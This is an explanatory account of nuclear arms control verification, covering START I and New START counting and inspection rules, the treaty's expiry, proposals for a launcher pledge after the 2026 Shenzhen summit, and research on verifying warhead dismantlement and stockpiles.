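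START I also dealt with the encryption that had caused disputes over SALT II. A missile in a test flight sends back *telemetry*, a stream of measurements such as its acceleration. The State Department's *START Treaty* required each side to broadcast these measurements unencrypted and hand over the tapes and the information needed to interpret them. Analysts could use the acceleration and the timing of separations to estimate the payload and the number of re-entry vehicles. Each side could hide some measurements on up to 11 flights a year, but only those from the front section of the missile. The exchange made attributed numbers much harder to falsify, but it covered only test flights, and a missile in a silo might carry a different payload from the one tested.

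### Rules for missiles on lorries and trains

Mobile missile launchers are harder to see than silos, so START I included rules to make them easier to monitor. Lorry-mounted launchers had to be based in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each, and the shelters there could not be large enough to hold more than the declared number. The launchers could leave for training, but had to stay within a deployment area of at most 125,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Greece. Moving them to a new base required notice.

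Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to display some of its mobile launchers or bombers. For road-mobile launchers, crews had 12 hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the launchers at least halfway out, and had to keep them there until 18 hours after the request. One request could cover at most a tenth of the road-mobile launchers, all at one base. In 12 hours, a side could move a few launchers within the base but could not bring many back from distant hiding places.

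The factory gate supplied what these displays could not. Each mobile ICBM carried a serial number, and inspectors at Votkinsk counted the missiles as they left. The result was a simple balance:

missiles now = missiles at the start + production − test launches − missiles destroyed

If 100 missiles left the factory, and the Soviet Union launched 15 and destroyed 25, its stock should have grown by 60. This sum contains no measurement error, unlike the plutonium balance of a reprocessing plant, but it depends on a correct opening declaration and the absence of a secret second factory. Inspectors could visit three named plants in each country to look for covert assembly, and START I restricted where the large solid-fuel motors could be. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) describes the purpose as gaining some confidence that the other side was not secretly building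 missiles designed to be very hard to find.

START I capped spare mobile missiles at 250 a side, because a mobile launcher can be reloaded more easily than a silo, but it did not cap spare missiles for silos and submarines. It also let either side disperse its mobile missiles in a crisis for as long as it chose and suspend inspections during that time. Negotiators accepted this gap in verification because mobile missiles are not much use as a deterrent if the enemy can always find them.

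### How launchers left the count

A launcher counted toward the treaty limits until its owner had converted or destroyed it by an agreed procedure. Crews had to destroy silos in place by blowing up or digging out the upper part, then leave the hole open long enough for satellites to record it. They cut up bombers and left the pieces in the open. Mobile missiles and their launchers normally had to go to special sites, where inspectors could watch them being destroyed.

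The rules were much looser for the missile from the silo. Its owner could keep it as a spare or make it unusable by any method. According to the American commentary, the cap on spare mobile missiles was the only provision that required either side to destroy ballistic missiles. The treaty did not require either side to dismantle warheads. These rules made elimination easy to confirm, but they let a country keep much of the weapon after destroying the launcher.

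### Whether launcher limits rewarded larger missiles

Critics of SALT argued that it had encouraged the most dangerous kind of missile. A state limited to a fixed number of silos gains most by putting the largest possible missile in each and filling it with warheads, which makes a first strike more tempting. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, it uses two single-warhead missiles for each silo, whereas one missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos. The Soviet Union, with 3,080 warheads on its 308 SS-18s, could have aimed two at each of the 1,054 American silos and had 972 left over.

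Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate SALT I, wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the unsolved problem was how to keep stability with "thousands of warheads on only hundreds of launchers". He also criticized a Soviet proposal to cut launchers by a quarter, which he thought would leave both sides' remaining forces more vulnerable. The Scowcroft Commission, a panel appointed by President Reagan, took a similar view in 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* quotes its recommendation to replace launcher limits with "equal levels of warheads of roughly equivalent yield". According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a group of senators urged Reagan to adopt the commission's ideas and to propose that each side retire two warheads for every new one it deployed.

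The magazine doubted that the Soviet Union would accept rules that removed its advantage in large missiles. Eight years later the Soviet government agreed in START I to halve its heavy ICBMs, from 308 to 154.

The main defence of SALT is that only a rough count was obtainable in 1972. No one could have verified a limit on warheads without inspectors. START I's attributed warhead numbers drew on two decades of experience and on data and access that Moscow had refused in the 1970s. Even the Scowcroft Commission expected to rely on "appropriate counting rules", which meant inferring the number of warheads from missiles and launchers.

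This defence is convincing about the choice of launchers, but less so about the decision to leave MIRVs unrestricted. The Soviet Union did not flight-test a MIRV until 1973, and the same radars and ships on which SALT II later depended could have monitored a ban on such tests in 1972. The obstacle was at least as much political as technical. A ban would have left the United States with the only tested system, which the Soviet Union would not accept, and the American military did not want to give up MIRVs.

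START I largely corrected the incentive to put more warheads on each missile by counting the warheads attributed to each launcher as well as the launcher itself. Under SALT I, replacing a single-warhead missile with a ten-warhead one left a side's count unchanged. Under START I, it used up nine more of the 4,900 warheads allowed on missiles. A side that used its whole quota of 1,600 delivery vehicles for missiles could give them only about three warheads each on average.

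## New START: counting warheads on deployed missiles

START I counted every deployed SS-18 as carrying ten warheads, regardless of how many it carried. New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague in April 2010, instead counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, describe it as the first treaty with provisions for counting a missile's warheads directly. Satellites cannot show what is under a nose cone, so the new rule required inspectors to have access to within a few metres of the missile.

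### Three limits

The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 and gave each country seven years to reach its limits.

| Limit | What counted towards it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | To cap the warheads ready for use |
| 700 | Deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers | To cap the missiles and aircraft that could deliver them |
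| 800 | Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | To prevent a reserve of empty launchers |

Without the limit of 800, a country could have kept 700 loaded launchers and dug 300 empty silos, then filled the silos from its stock of spare missiles in a crisis. Empty silos and the tubes of a submarine in overhaul therefore counted towards the 800 but not the 700. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, which are of little use without launchers, but it required countries to keep them at declared facilities away from the deployed force.

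Every re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as a warhead, even if it held a conventional explosive, so inspectors never had to find out what was inside.

### How inspectors checked one missile

Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors had four hours after landing to name the base they wanted to see. The host country then had an hour to freeze activity there. No missile or closed vehicle big enough to hold one could leave, and crews could not open silo doors or start adding or removing re-entry vehicles.

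At the base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. Because the hosts had to give these figures before they knew which missile would be chosen, the inspectors could discover an incorrect figure for any of them.

If the missile was in a silo, the inspectors first checked the silo's coordinates with a satellite receiver to confirm it was the right one. They watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened the silo door, and they kept the missile's front section, or the vehicle carrying it, in view. The crew could prepare the front section out of sight in a room, but only after the inspectors had checked that the room held no other re-entry vehicles. The inspectors then watched or sealed the exits.

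The crew could put a separate cover over each re-entry vehicle to hide its design. Inspectors saw the covers beforehand and could measure the rigid ones, which made it hard to hide two re-entry vehicles under one cover. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away. If the hosts had declared four warheads and the inspectors counted four covered cones, the declaration was correct for that missile. Three cones would have shown the declaration to be wrong, whereas START I's inspectors checked only for too many warheads, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

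A front section might also carry objects that were not re-entry vehicles. The hosts could use a neutron detector to show that such an object was not nuclear, since plutonium emits neutrons. They measured the background radiation at least 50 metres away and compared the object's reading with a threshold:

threshold = background + 4 × √background

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. Both readings were averages of two measurements, so chance alone would make the difference between them vary by about 10 counts. A harmless object would exceed the threshold only about once in 30,000 tests.

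### Serial numbers, notifications and quotas

Each missile and heavy bomber carried a *unique identifier*, a permanent serial number that its owner applied and reported to the other side. The number also appeared on the missile's canister and on or near its launcher. The two countries exchanged a database of their forces and notified each other when missiles moved. If inspectors read a number at a base while the database listed that missile at a depot 1,000 kilometres away, the owner had to explain the difference. A missile missing from the database would have been stronger evidence of cheating, but inspectors had to find it first.

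Notifications also replaced the inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk plant, who left when START I expired in December 2009. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant and then report its arrival, so that American satellites could watch for it. The two sides exchanged telemetry from up to five missile tests a year. They needed less telemetry than under START I because they no longer had to infer the number of warheads from flight tests.

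Each country could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles or bombers, where inspectors could count warheads. The other eight were "Type Two" visits to places that held only non-deployed systems.

Ten visits a year are a small sample. Suppose a country put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles. If all ten Type One visits went to missile bases and the inspectors picked one missile at random each time, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the country overloaded 20% of its missiles, the chance would be 89%. The inspections were therefore much better at deterring large violations than small ones.

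### One force under different rules

In this invented example, a country has 20 missiles of a type to which START I attributed eight warheads, but each missile carries three. It also has five bombers, each of which START I counted as ten warheads, although each can carry 20 cruise missiles.

| | START I | New START | Missiles as loaded, bombers full | Everything full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles | 160 | 60 | 60 | 160 |
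| 5 bombers | 50 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 210 | 65 | 160 | 260 |

Switching from START I's counting rules to New START's reduces the count by 69% without removing any warheads. Comparing the two treaties' headline limits is therefore misleading. The Arms Control Association calculates that New START's limit of 1,550 is 74% below START I's limit of 6,000, but part of that difference comes from the change in counting rules.

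New START's warhead figure for missiles was accurate on the day of the count, but its figure for bombers followed a convention that counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. START I had applied this rule only to heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles. In September 2022 the United States had 43 deployed heavy bombers, which counted as 43 warheads, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers.

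### From 328 inspections to none

The first data exchange showed that the United States would have to cut much more than Russia to meet the limits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers in February 2011, and 1,124 launchers and bombers in all. Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, and 865 launchers and bombers in all. Russia already met two of the three limits on the day the treaty took effect.

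These figures support critics' argument in 2010, recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, that Russia was likely to reduce its forces with or without an agreement. But the United States also wanted the inspections, which had lapsed with START I. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress in June 2010 that without the treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing".

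Each side used its full quota of 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications in the treaty's first decade, or about six notifications a day. The combined maximum for the first nine years was 324 inspections, so the two countries must have used nearly all of their quotas in that period.

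The United States and Russia suspended inspections by agreement in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. The State Department (2023) reports that Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2023 the United States declared this refusal a violation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States still thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant.

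On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its participation, and by March it had stopped sending notifications. President Vladimir Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms control talks include France and the United Kingdom. He later said that Russia would keep to the central limits. The United States responded by withholding data of its own, including telemetry.

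In its last judgement on the treaty, the State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying, because Russia had blocked inspections and withheld data. It had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times during the year. Without inspections, the United States could not rule out a few dozen extra warheads, though it could rule out thousands. Russia's last declared total, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, so two more would have exceeded the limit of 1,550.

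In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. An Atlantic Council paper had argued against accepting the offer because the United States was likely to face two nuclear peers and could not verify Russian compliance. The prospect of two nuclear peers is a real reason to want different limits, but the argument about verification is weaker, because letting the treaty expire did nothing to improve American knowledge of Russia's forces.

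### What satellites can still establish

Satellites can count silos, missile submarines and bombers about as well as they could in 1972, though with much sharper images. Missile launchers on lorries remain harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use government or commercial satellites to verify each other's fixed and mobile launchers and track their bombers, without sending inspectors. States could display launchers on request, much as crews did under START I by opening shelter roofs.

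Satellite images still do not show what is inside a closed silo. Intelligence services have other sources, and the American estimate of Russia's warheads in 2024 came entirely from such national means. But if they suspect a small excess, that is an estimate with an unknown margin of error, whereas an inspector can count exactly how many covered cones a missile carries.

The gap matters because both countries can *upload*, or put more warheads on the missiles they already have. Each of the 400 deployed American ICBMs carries one warhead, and about half could carry three, which would raise the total to 800. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add another 400 to 500 warheads on submarines, and that Russia could add about 400 on ICBMs and 200 to 300 on submarines. Including bomber weapons, both deployed arsenals could nearly double without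 new launchers.

Uploading takes time, which gives the other side some chance of noticing it. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks, but submarines would have to return to port in turn over many months. Satellites might detect unusual traffic at the bases, but they would not show how many warheads crews had loaded onto the missiles.

### The Shenzhen declaration and a limit without inspectors

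On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their joint statement (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026) has two sentences on nuclear weapons. In them, the three presidents repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war and that no country should ever fight one, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026) note that the statement contains no commitment to reduce arsenals and no date for the dialogue. China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

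Two days later the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis suggested an agenda for the dialogue. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that each president pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers in total, as long as the other two do the same. The pledge would revive one of New START's three limits as a political commitment, without a treaty or inspections. Each country would only have to state which of its systems count.

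Lewis chose missiles and bombers because the three countries' numbers are much closer there than in warheads. The United States and Russia each have around 4,000 warheads or more, while *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600. Neither of the larger powers will cut to China's level, and Lewis thinks verifying such a cut would take inspections beyond anything China has accepted. All three countries already have fewer than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so none would have to dismantle anything.

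| | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Room below 700 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (September 2022) | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (September 2022) | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | About 492 | About 208 |
| China, if every launcher is loaded | About 642 | About 58 |

He wants to act now mainly because China's build-up has no clear endpoint. He expects it to push the United States into uploading warheads first and building more missiles and bombers later, with Russia following. Governments find such increases hard to stop once they have planned and budgeted for them. He also cites a partial precedent from late 2009, when the White House proposed a short political pledge to stay within START I's limits after the treaty expired. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. A pledge without inspectors avoids that obstacle.

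Lewis concedes that rules written for American and Russian forces do not fit China's forces well. China has about 150 more ICBM launchers than deployed ICBMs, and many of the extra launchers are empty silos. New START inspectors could ask to see inside a silo declared empty, but under the pledge China could load one without anyone else being sure. The simplest remedy would be to count every silo as full, as START I did. Satellites could then check the count, but China would have room for only about 58 more launchers, which might be fewer than it wants. China's H-6N bomber, which has a shorter range than the American and Russian bombers, is a smaller problem because counting it would add only about 20 to the total.

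He also concedes that the pledge caps launchers, not warheads, and would not stop China from moving towards parity. If China put a missile with three warheads in each of its 622 or so ICBM and submarine launchers, it would have 1,866 warheads, more than New START allowed either party, and still have fewer than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States could also freely add warheads to its missiles. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (American Enterprise Institute), argues that the Trump administration would be right to do so.

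Lewis answers that the pledge is meant to give the three governments time for talks, not to provide a precise account. That is a fair defence of a measure that requires so little, but the pledge does not restrict uploading, the step he expects first. Uploading can begin within months, whereas the new missiles and bombers that the pledge would limit take years to build. The pledge would serve its purpose if the governments used the time to negotiate over warheads, but if they did not, their deployed arsenals could double without any of them breaking it.

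## Why total warhead stockpiles have not been verified

New START's inspectors could count the warheads on deployed missiles but not those in storage. The *Hiroshima Report 2026* (Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 2026) states that the American stockpile held 3,748 warheads in 2023 and that about 2,000 retired ones were awaiting dismantlement. The treaty's limit of 1,550 therefore covered fewer than half of those in the stockpile. The treaty did not cover shorter-range weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) cites a US estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of them. The United States reports that it dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, but no treaty gave another country the right to check.

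### A small object with a secret design

A closed container in a depot looks the same whether it holds a warhead, a training dummy or nothing, so inspectors would have to go inside the depot and test the container. They could not open it, because a close look at a warhead would reveal its design. If the inspectors came from a country without nuclear weapons, showing them the design would also breach the NPT, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire them.

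Radiation detectors can examine a closed container, but shielding defeats many of them. About a millimetre of lead stops most of the gamma rays that identify uranium-235. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) describes how customs officers screened a container they had flagged as high-risk and still missed the uranium in it. Active detectors are more reliable. They fire neutrons at an object and look for the extra neutrons released when nuclei split. But a strong response shows only that the object contains fissile material, which could be reactor fuel.

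### The Black Sea experiment

In the late 1980s the Soviet Union wanted START I to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that the United States replied that no one could verify such a limit because the missiles were small and inconspicuous. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet government let scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council test a detector on a real warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The navy had left only one cruise missile on the ship.

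The Americans placed a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray, on the launch tube about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Cochran (2011), who led the team, recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that a KGB officer enforced a ten-minute limit, but that the scientists collected about 24 minutes of data by including set-up and calibration periods. The gamma-ray energies showed that the warhead contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and that some of the uranium had previously been in a reactor. Neutron detectors on a Soviet helicopter picked up the plutonium from as far as 76 metres away.

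Two of the seven experiments failed to find the warhead. A detector on a vessel alongside could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel, and a detector on shore was too far away. Conditions were otherwise favourable because the warhead was unshielded, above deck and in a known place. The scientists agreed that shielding or a nearby reactor could have hidden it.

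The American team concluded that a short measurement would not reveal sensitive design information, but Russia's weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran was told that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had identified the warhead's general type by comparing the data with a library of American designs. The detector could therefore reveal more about a visible warhead than its owner wanted, even though it could miss a hidden one.

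In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships. Both countries removed them without a treaty or joint inspections.

### Attributes and templates

An *attribute measurement* tests whether an object has properties that its owner has declared. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA that ran from 1996 to 2002, took this approach to plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists the three agreed attributes. The object had to contain plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, as in weapon-grade material, and the plutonium had to exceed an agreed mass.

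Measuring the mass of plutonium in an object takes two instruments. A neutron counter measures the amount of plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and emits neutrons, and a gamma detector measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. If the readings are 200 grams and 0.05, the object contains 200 ÷ 0.05 = 4,000 grams of plutonium-239, or 4.2 kilograms of the two isotopes together. It passes if the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms.

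A plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium would pass too. The owner could remove half the plutonium from the object in the example, and the object would still exceed the threshold. A higher threshold would make this harder, but it would also reveal more to inspectors about how much plutonium the design uses.

*Template comparison* is stricter. It tests whether an object's radiation pattern matches that of a reference warhead, so a lump of plutonium or a half-emptied weapon should fail. But if the reference is a fake, copies of it will pass. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) call the difficulty of establishing that the reference is genuine the "initialisation problem". The most promising remedy is to let inspectors choose a warhead from a deployed missile as the reference, because a country that armed its missiles with dummies would weaken its own deterrent.

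### A device that answers yes or no

Both tests produce readings that the owner wants to keep secret. An *information barrier* is a set of equipment and procedures that processes these readings out of sight and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway built a version that shows a green or red light and then deletes the data. The trilateral design had no hard drives and stored secret readings only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A separate "security watchdog" cut the power if anyone opened the device.

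Each side has to be sure that the other has not tampered with the device. The inspectors could hide a recorder in it, and the owner could hide a switch that turns the light green for a fake warhead. Joint design helps, as does letting inspectors ask for any component to be swapped before use so they can examine the original. But the owner cannot let them examine the data processor after it has handled secret readings. Inspectors also want to test the device on known samples, but they cannot independently check the contents of other warheads, which would be the closest match. They have to use unclassified plutonium instead, which may behave quite differently.

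American laboratories built two prototypes for this kind of inspection, and the second, demonstrated in 2000, measured six attributes. Engineers spent much time tracking down intermittent faults in both prototypes, because the faults appeared only in secure mode, when diagnostic information was hidden. The Trilateral Initiative held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an IAEA symposium paper. It left a model agreement that Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think could still serve as the basis for inspections, but it never brought any weapon plutonium under IAEA monitoring.

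### Rehearsals with imitation warheads

Britain and Norway tested a whole dismantlement process in June 2009. They swapped roles to avoid spreading weapons secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling an "Odin" bomb, and British experts played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Inspectors swept rooms for hidden radioactive sources, then sealed the rooms with tags containing glitter. They photographed the glitter's random pattern so that they could detect a substituted seal.

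The information barrier gave a green light all four times, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Unsealed tools under covers could also have concealed material. The inspectors still had high confidence that the declared object had moved through the whole process, but they could not confirm that it had been an Odin bomb to begin with.

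The next exercise, in December 2010, was at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where Britain designs and maintains its warheads. This time Norwegians were the inspectors, and the British hosts had instructions to put security first. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors received no building plans and could not learn how the warhead container was made. They therefore could not judge whether their seals and detector would work, and they left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process. In 2009 the hosts' cooperation had been "exemplary", and the contrast is worrying because a treaty's procedures must also work when the host is unhelpful.

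By 2014 the two countries had tested the barrier on real plutonium, and it could recognise weapon-grade material in a laboratory, but they still called it a research tool. Britain also rehearsed a monitored dismantlement with the United States in 2010 and 2011, which Hauck and Russell (2016) describe in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in December 2014, extended this work to a larger group, now 28 countries. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that international monitoring of warhead dismantlement should be possible, although difficult challenges remain. Germany and France led practical exercises in 2019 and 2022 to test whether inspectors could confirm that nobody diverted material during a simulated dismantlement. A tabletop exercise in Brussels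 in June 2022 covered the transport and long-term storage of warheads, according to NTI (2022). At a meeting in Oslo in June 2025, the partnership was still refining its verification papers and considering further exercises on transport.

Russia and China observed the partnership's first phase but did not take part in the second. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a group of 21 experts to study disarmament verification from 2027 to 2029. Russia and the United States, which own most of the world's warheads, cast the only two votes against it.

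### Comparing warheads without recording their design

An information barrier measures secret information and must then protect it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a comparison that never records the secret information. They adapted the *zero-knowledge proof*, a method from cryptography for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which neutrons pass through an object into a row of detectors. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. The tubes contain no electronics in which either side could hide a switch or a recorder. Thicker or denser parts of the object stop more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form behind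 them, and the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the object's interior.

To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each tube with the bubbles that a genuine warhead would keep from forming. Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 and a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to form 500 bubbles at one position. The owner preloads 700. After the test, every tube should contain about 1,200 bubbles, as if no object had been there, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets through enough neutrons for 600 bubbles, that tube will show about 1,300, a difference of 100, whereas chance alone would normally change the count by only about 35 (√1,200).

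The owner could try to cheat by preloading the tubes to match a fake. The inspectors therefore decide at random which set of tubes goes with which object. Suppose they test ten objects, of which only the reference is genuine, and the owner has prepared nine sets of tubes for the fakes and one for the reference. There is a one-in-ten chance that the reference gets the right set and the fraud succeeds. If it gets a wrong set, and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the owner's total chance of escaping is

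0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A second independent round would reduce it to about 4%. A mismatch could also expose part of the genuine warhead's design, which gives the owner another reason to be honest.

Philippe and colleagues tried this with patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. The matching pattern gave the expected flat result. They easily detected a reversed pattern and the addition or removal of a steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, since a matching pattern would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes a similar comparison with slower neutrons and tests it in computer simulations. Both methods still need a genuine reference warhead.

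### Whether there are others

*Authentication*, or establishing that a particular object is a warhead, is partly solved, because inspectors have the object in front of them and can improve their instruments and procedures. Verifying completeness, or that a state has declared all its warheads, is much harder, because even if all 3,700 declared warheads pass the test, the state could still have another 100 in an undeclared bunker.

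Inspectors could try to work backwards from the nuclear material a country has produced, but even an honest country could not prove that it had no hidden warheads if its accounts had gaps like those in the US plutonium accounts. The accounts that the US Department of Energy published in 1996 showed 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than the measured stock. The gap came from five decades of measurement and record-keeping, and it amounts to 350 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

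Perry and Zhukov propose that each country hand over an encrypted record for every warhead. The encrypted record would reveal nothing by itself, but the owner could not alter it later without being caught. The other side could demand that the owner open selected records, then check them against what was at the site. Zero-knowledge proofs would also show that each movement obeyed the treaty without revealing where the warhead was.

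The records would come from the databases that both countries already use to manage their warheads. Perry and Zhukov argue that keeping false records would be dangerous, because a country might lose track of its own weapons or foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies. Their argument is persuasive for a whole arsenal, but less so for a small reserve that a government never entered in the main database. Encryption can stop a state from rewriting its declaration after a hidden warhead comes to light, but it can't show that the declaration was complete.

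### Verifying that warheads are absent

*Verifying the Absence of Nuclear Weapons* (Podvig, 2023) suggests that states start by moving warheads away from their missiles and aircraft into central stores. Inspectors would then check that none remained at other agreed sites. This would be easier than verifying total stockpiles because inspectors would not have to examine a real warhead, so the owner would have much less to hide. New START already allowed neutron measurements for a similar purpose.

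UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, rehearsed such an inspection on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment*, the organisers obtained commercial satellite images to check that nobody removed anything while the inspectors were on their way and that the site plan was accurate. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, describes how inspectors at the site used neutron and gamma measurements to confirm that selected items were not nuclear.

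Shielding is less of a problem when inspectors are checking that a site declared empty has no warheads. A heavily shielded box may defeat a detector, but inspectors can refuse to accept it as harmless until the host opens it or otherwise shows what it contains. A violation is also easy to recognise, because a single warhead at the site would be a breach, whatever the size of the total stockpile.

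An inspection to confirm that warheads are absent covers only the agreed sites on the day of the visit. A state could keep warheads at an undeclared depot or bring them back after the inspectors leave. But if the central stores are far from the bases, returning many warheads would require convoys and loading work that satellites might detect. An absence agreement could therefore give other governments some warning before a country rearmed its missiles, even if they didn't know how many warheads it owned.

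## Evidence from other treaties on what can be verified

Political scientists have studied whether concealment and secrecy, the two problems that make warheads hard to verify, also explain why states have managed to limit some other weapons but not others.

### Twenty-four weapon technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or a vehicle for one since industrialisation began around 1760. They drew on existing lists of military technologies and checked them against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components such as engines and semiconductors, which states have had little reason to limit. Most of these would have scored as hard to control, and no treaty restricts them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. This left 24 technologies, from machine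 guns to satellites.

Each technology received a high or low score for distinguishability (how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones) and for integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use it). Distinguishability depends on how much the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies tend to spread. Some scores changed over time, so there are 29 cases for the 24 technologies.

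| Military uses easy to distinguish | Widely used | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements on both, at first without inspectors |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Agreements on three, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, combat aircraft | Many agreements, with no inspections or tightly restricted ones |
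| No | Yes | 5 | Satellites since 1970, cyber weapons | One agreement, on biological weapons, without inspections |

### Missiles, reactors, ships and satellites

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space flights used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily tell the two programmes apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides concluded SALT I.

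Nuclear technology scored low on both counts, and governments' worries about inspections were fairly narrow. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also thought inspections would help show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

Warships have heavy armour and large guns that merchant ships lack, so the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited warships without inspections. Combat aircraft are also easy to recognise, but they are smaller and move around, and inspectors who visit an airbase may see much besides the aircraft. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed visits but restricted when they took place and what area they covered.

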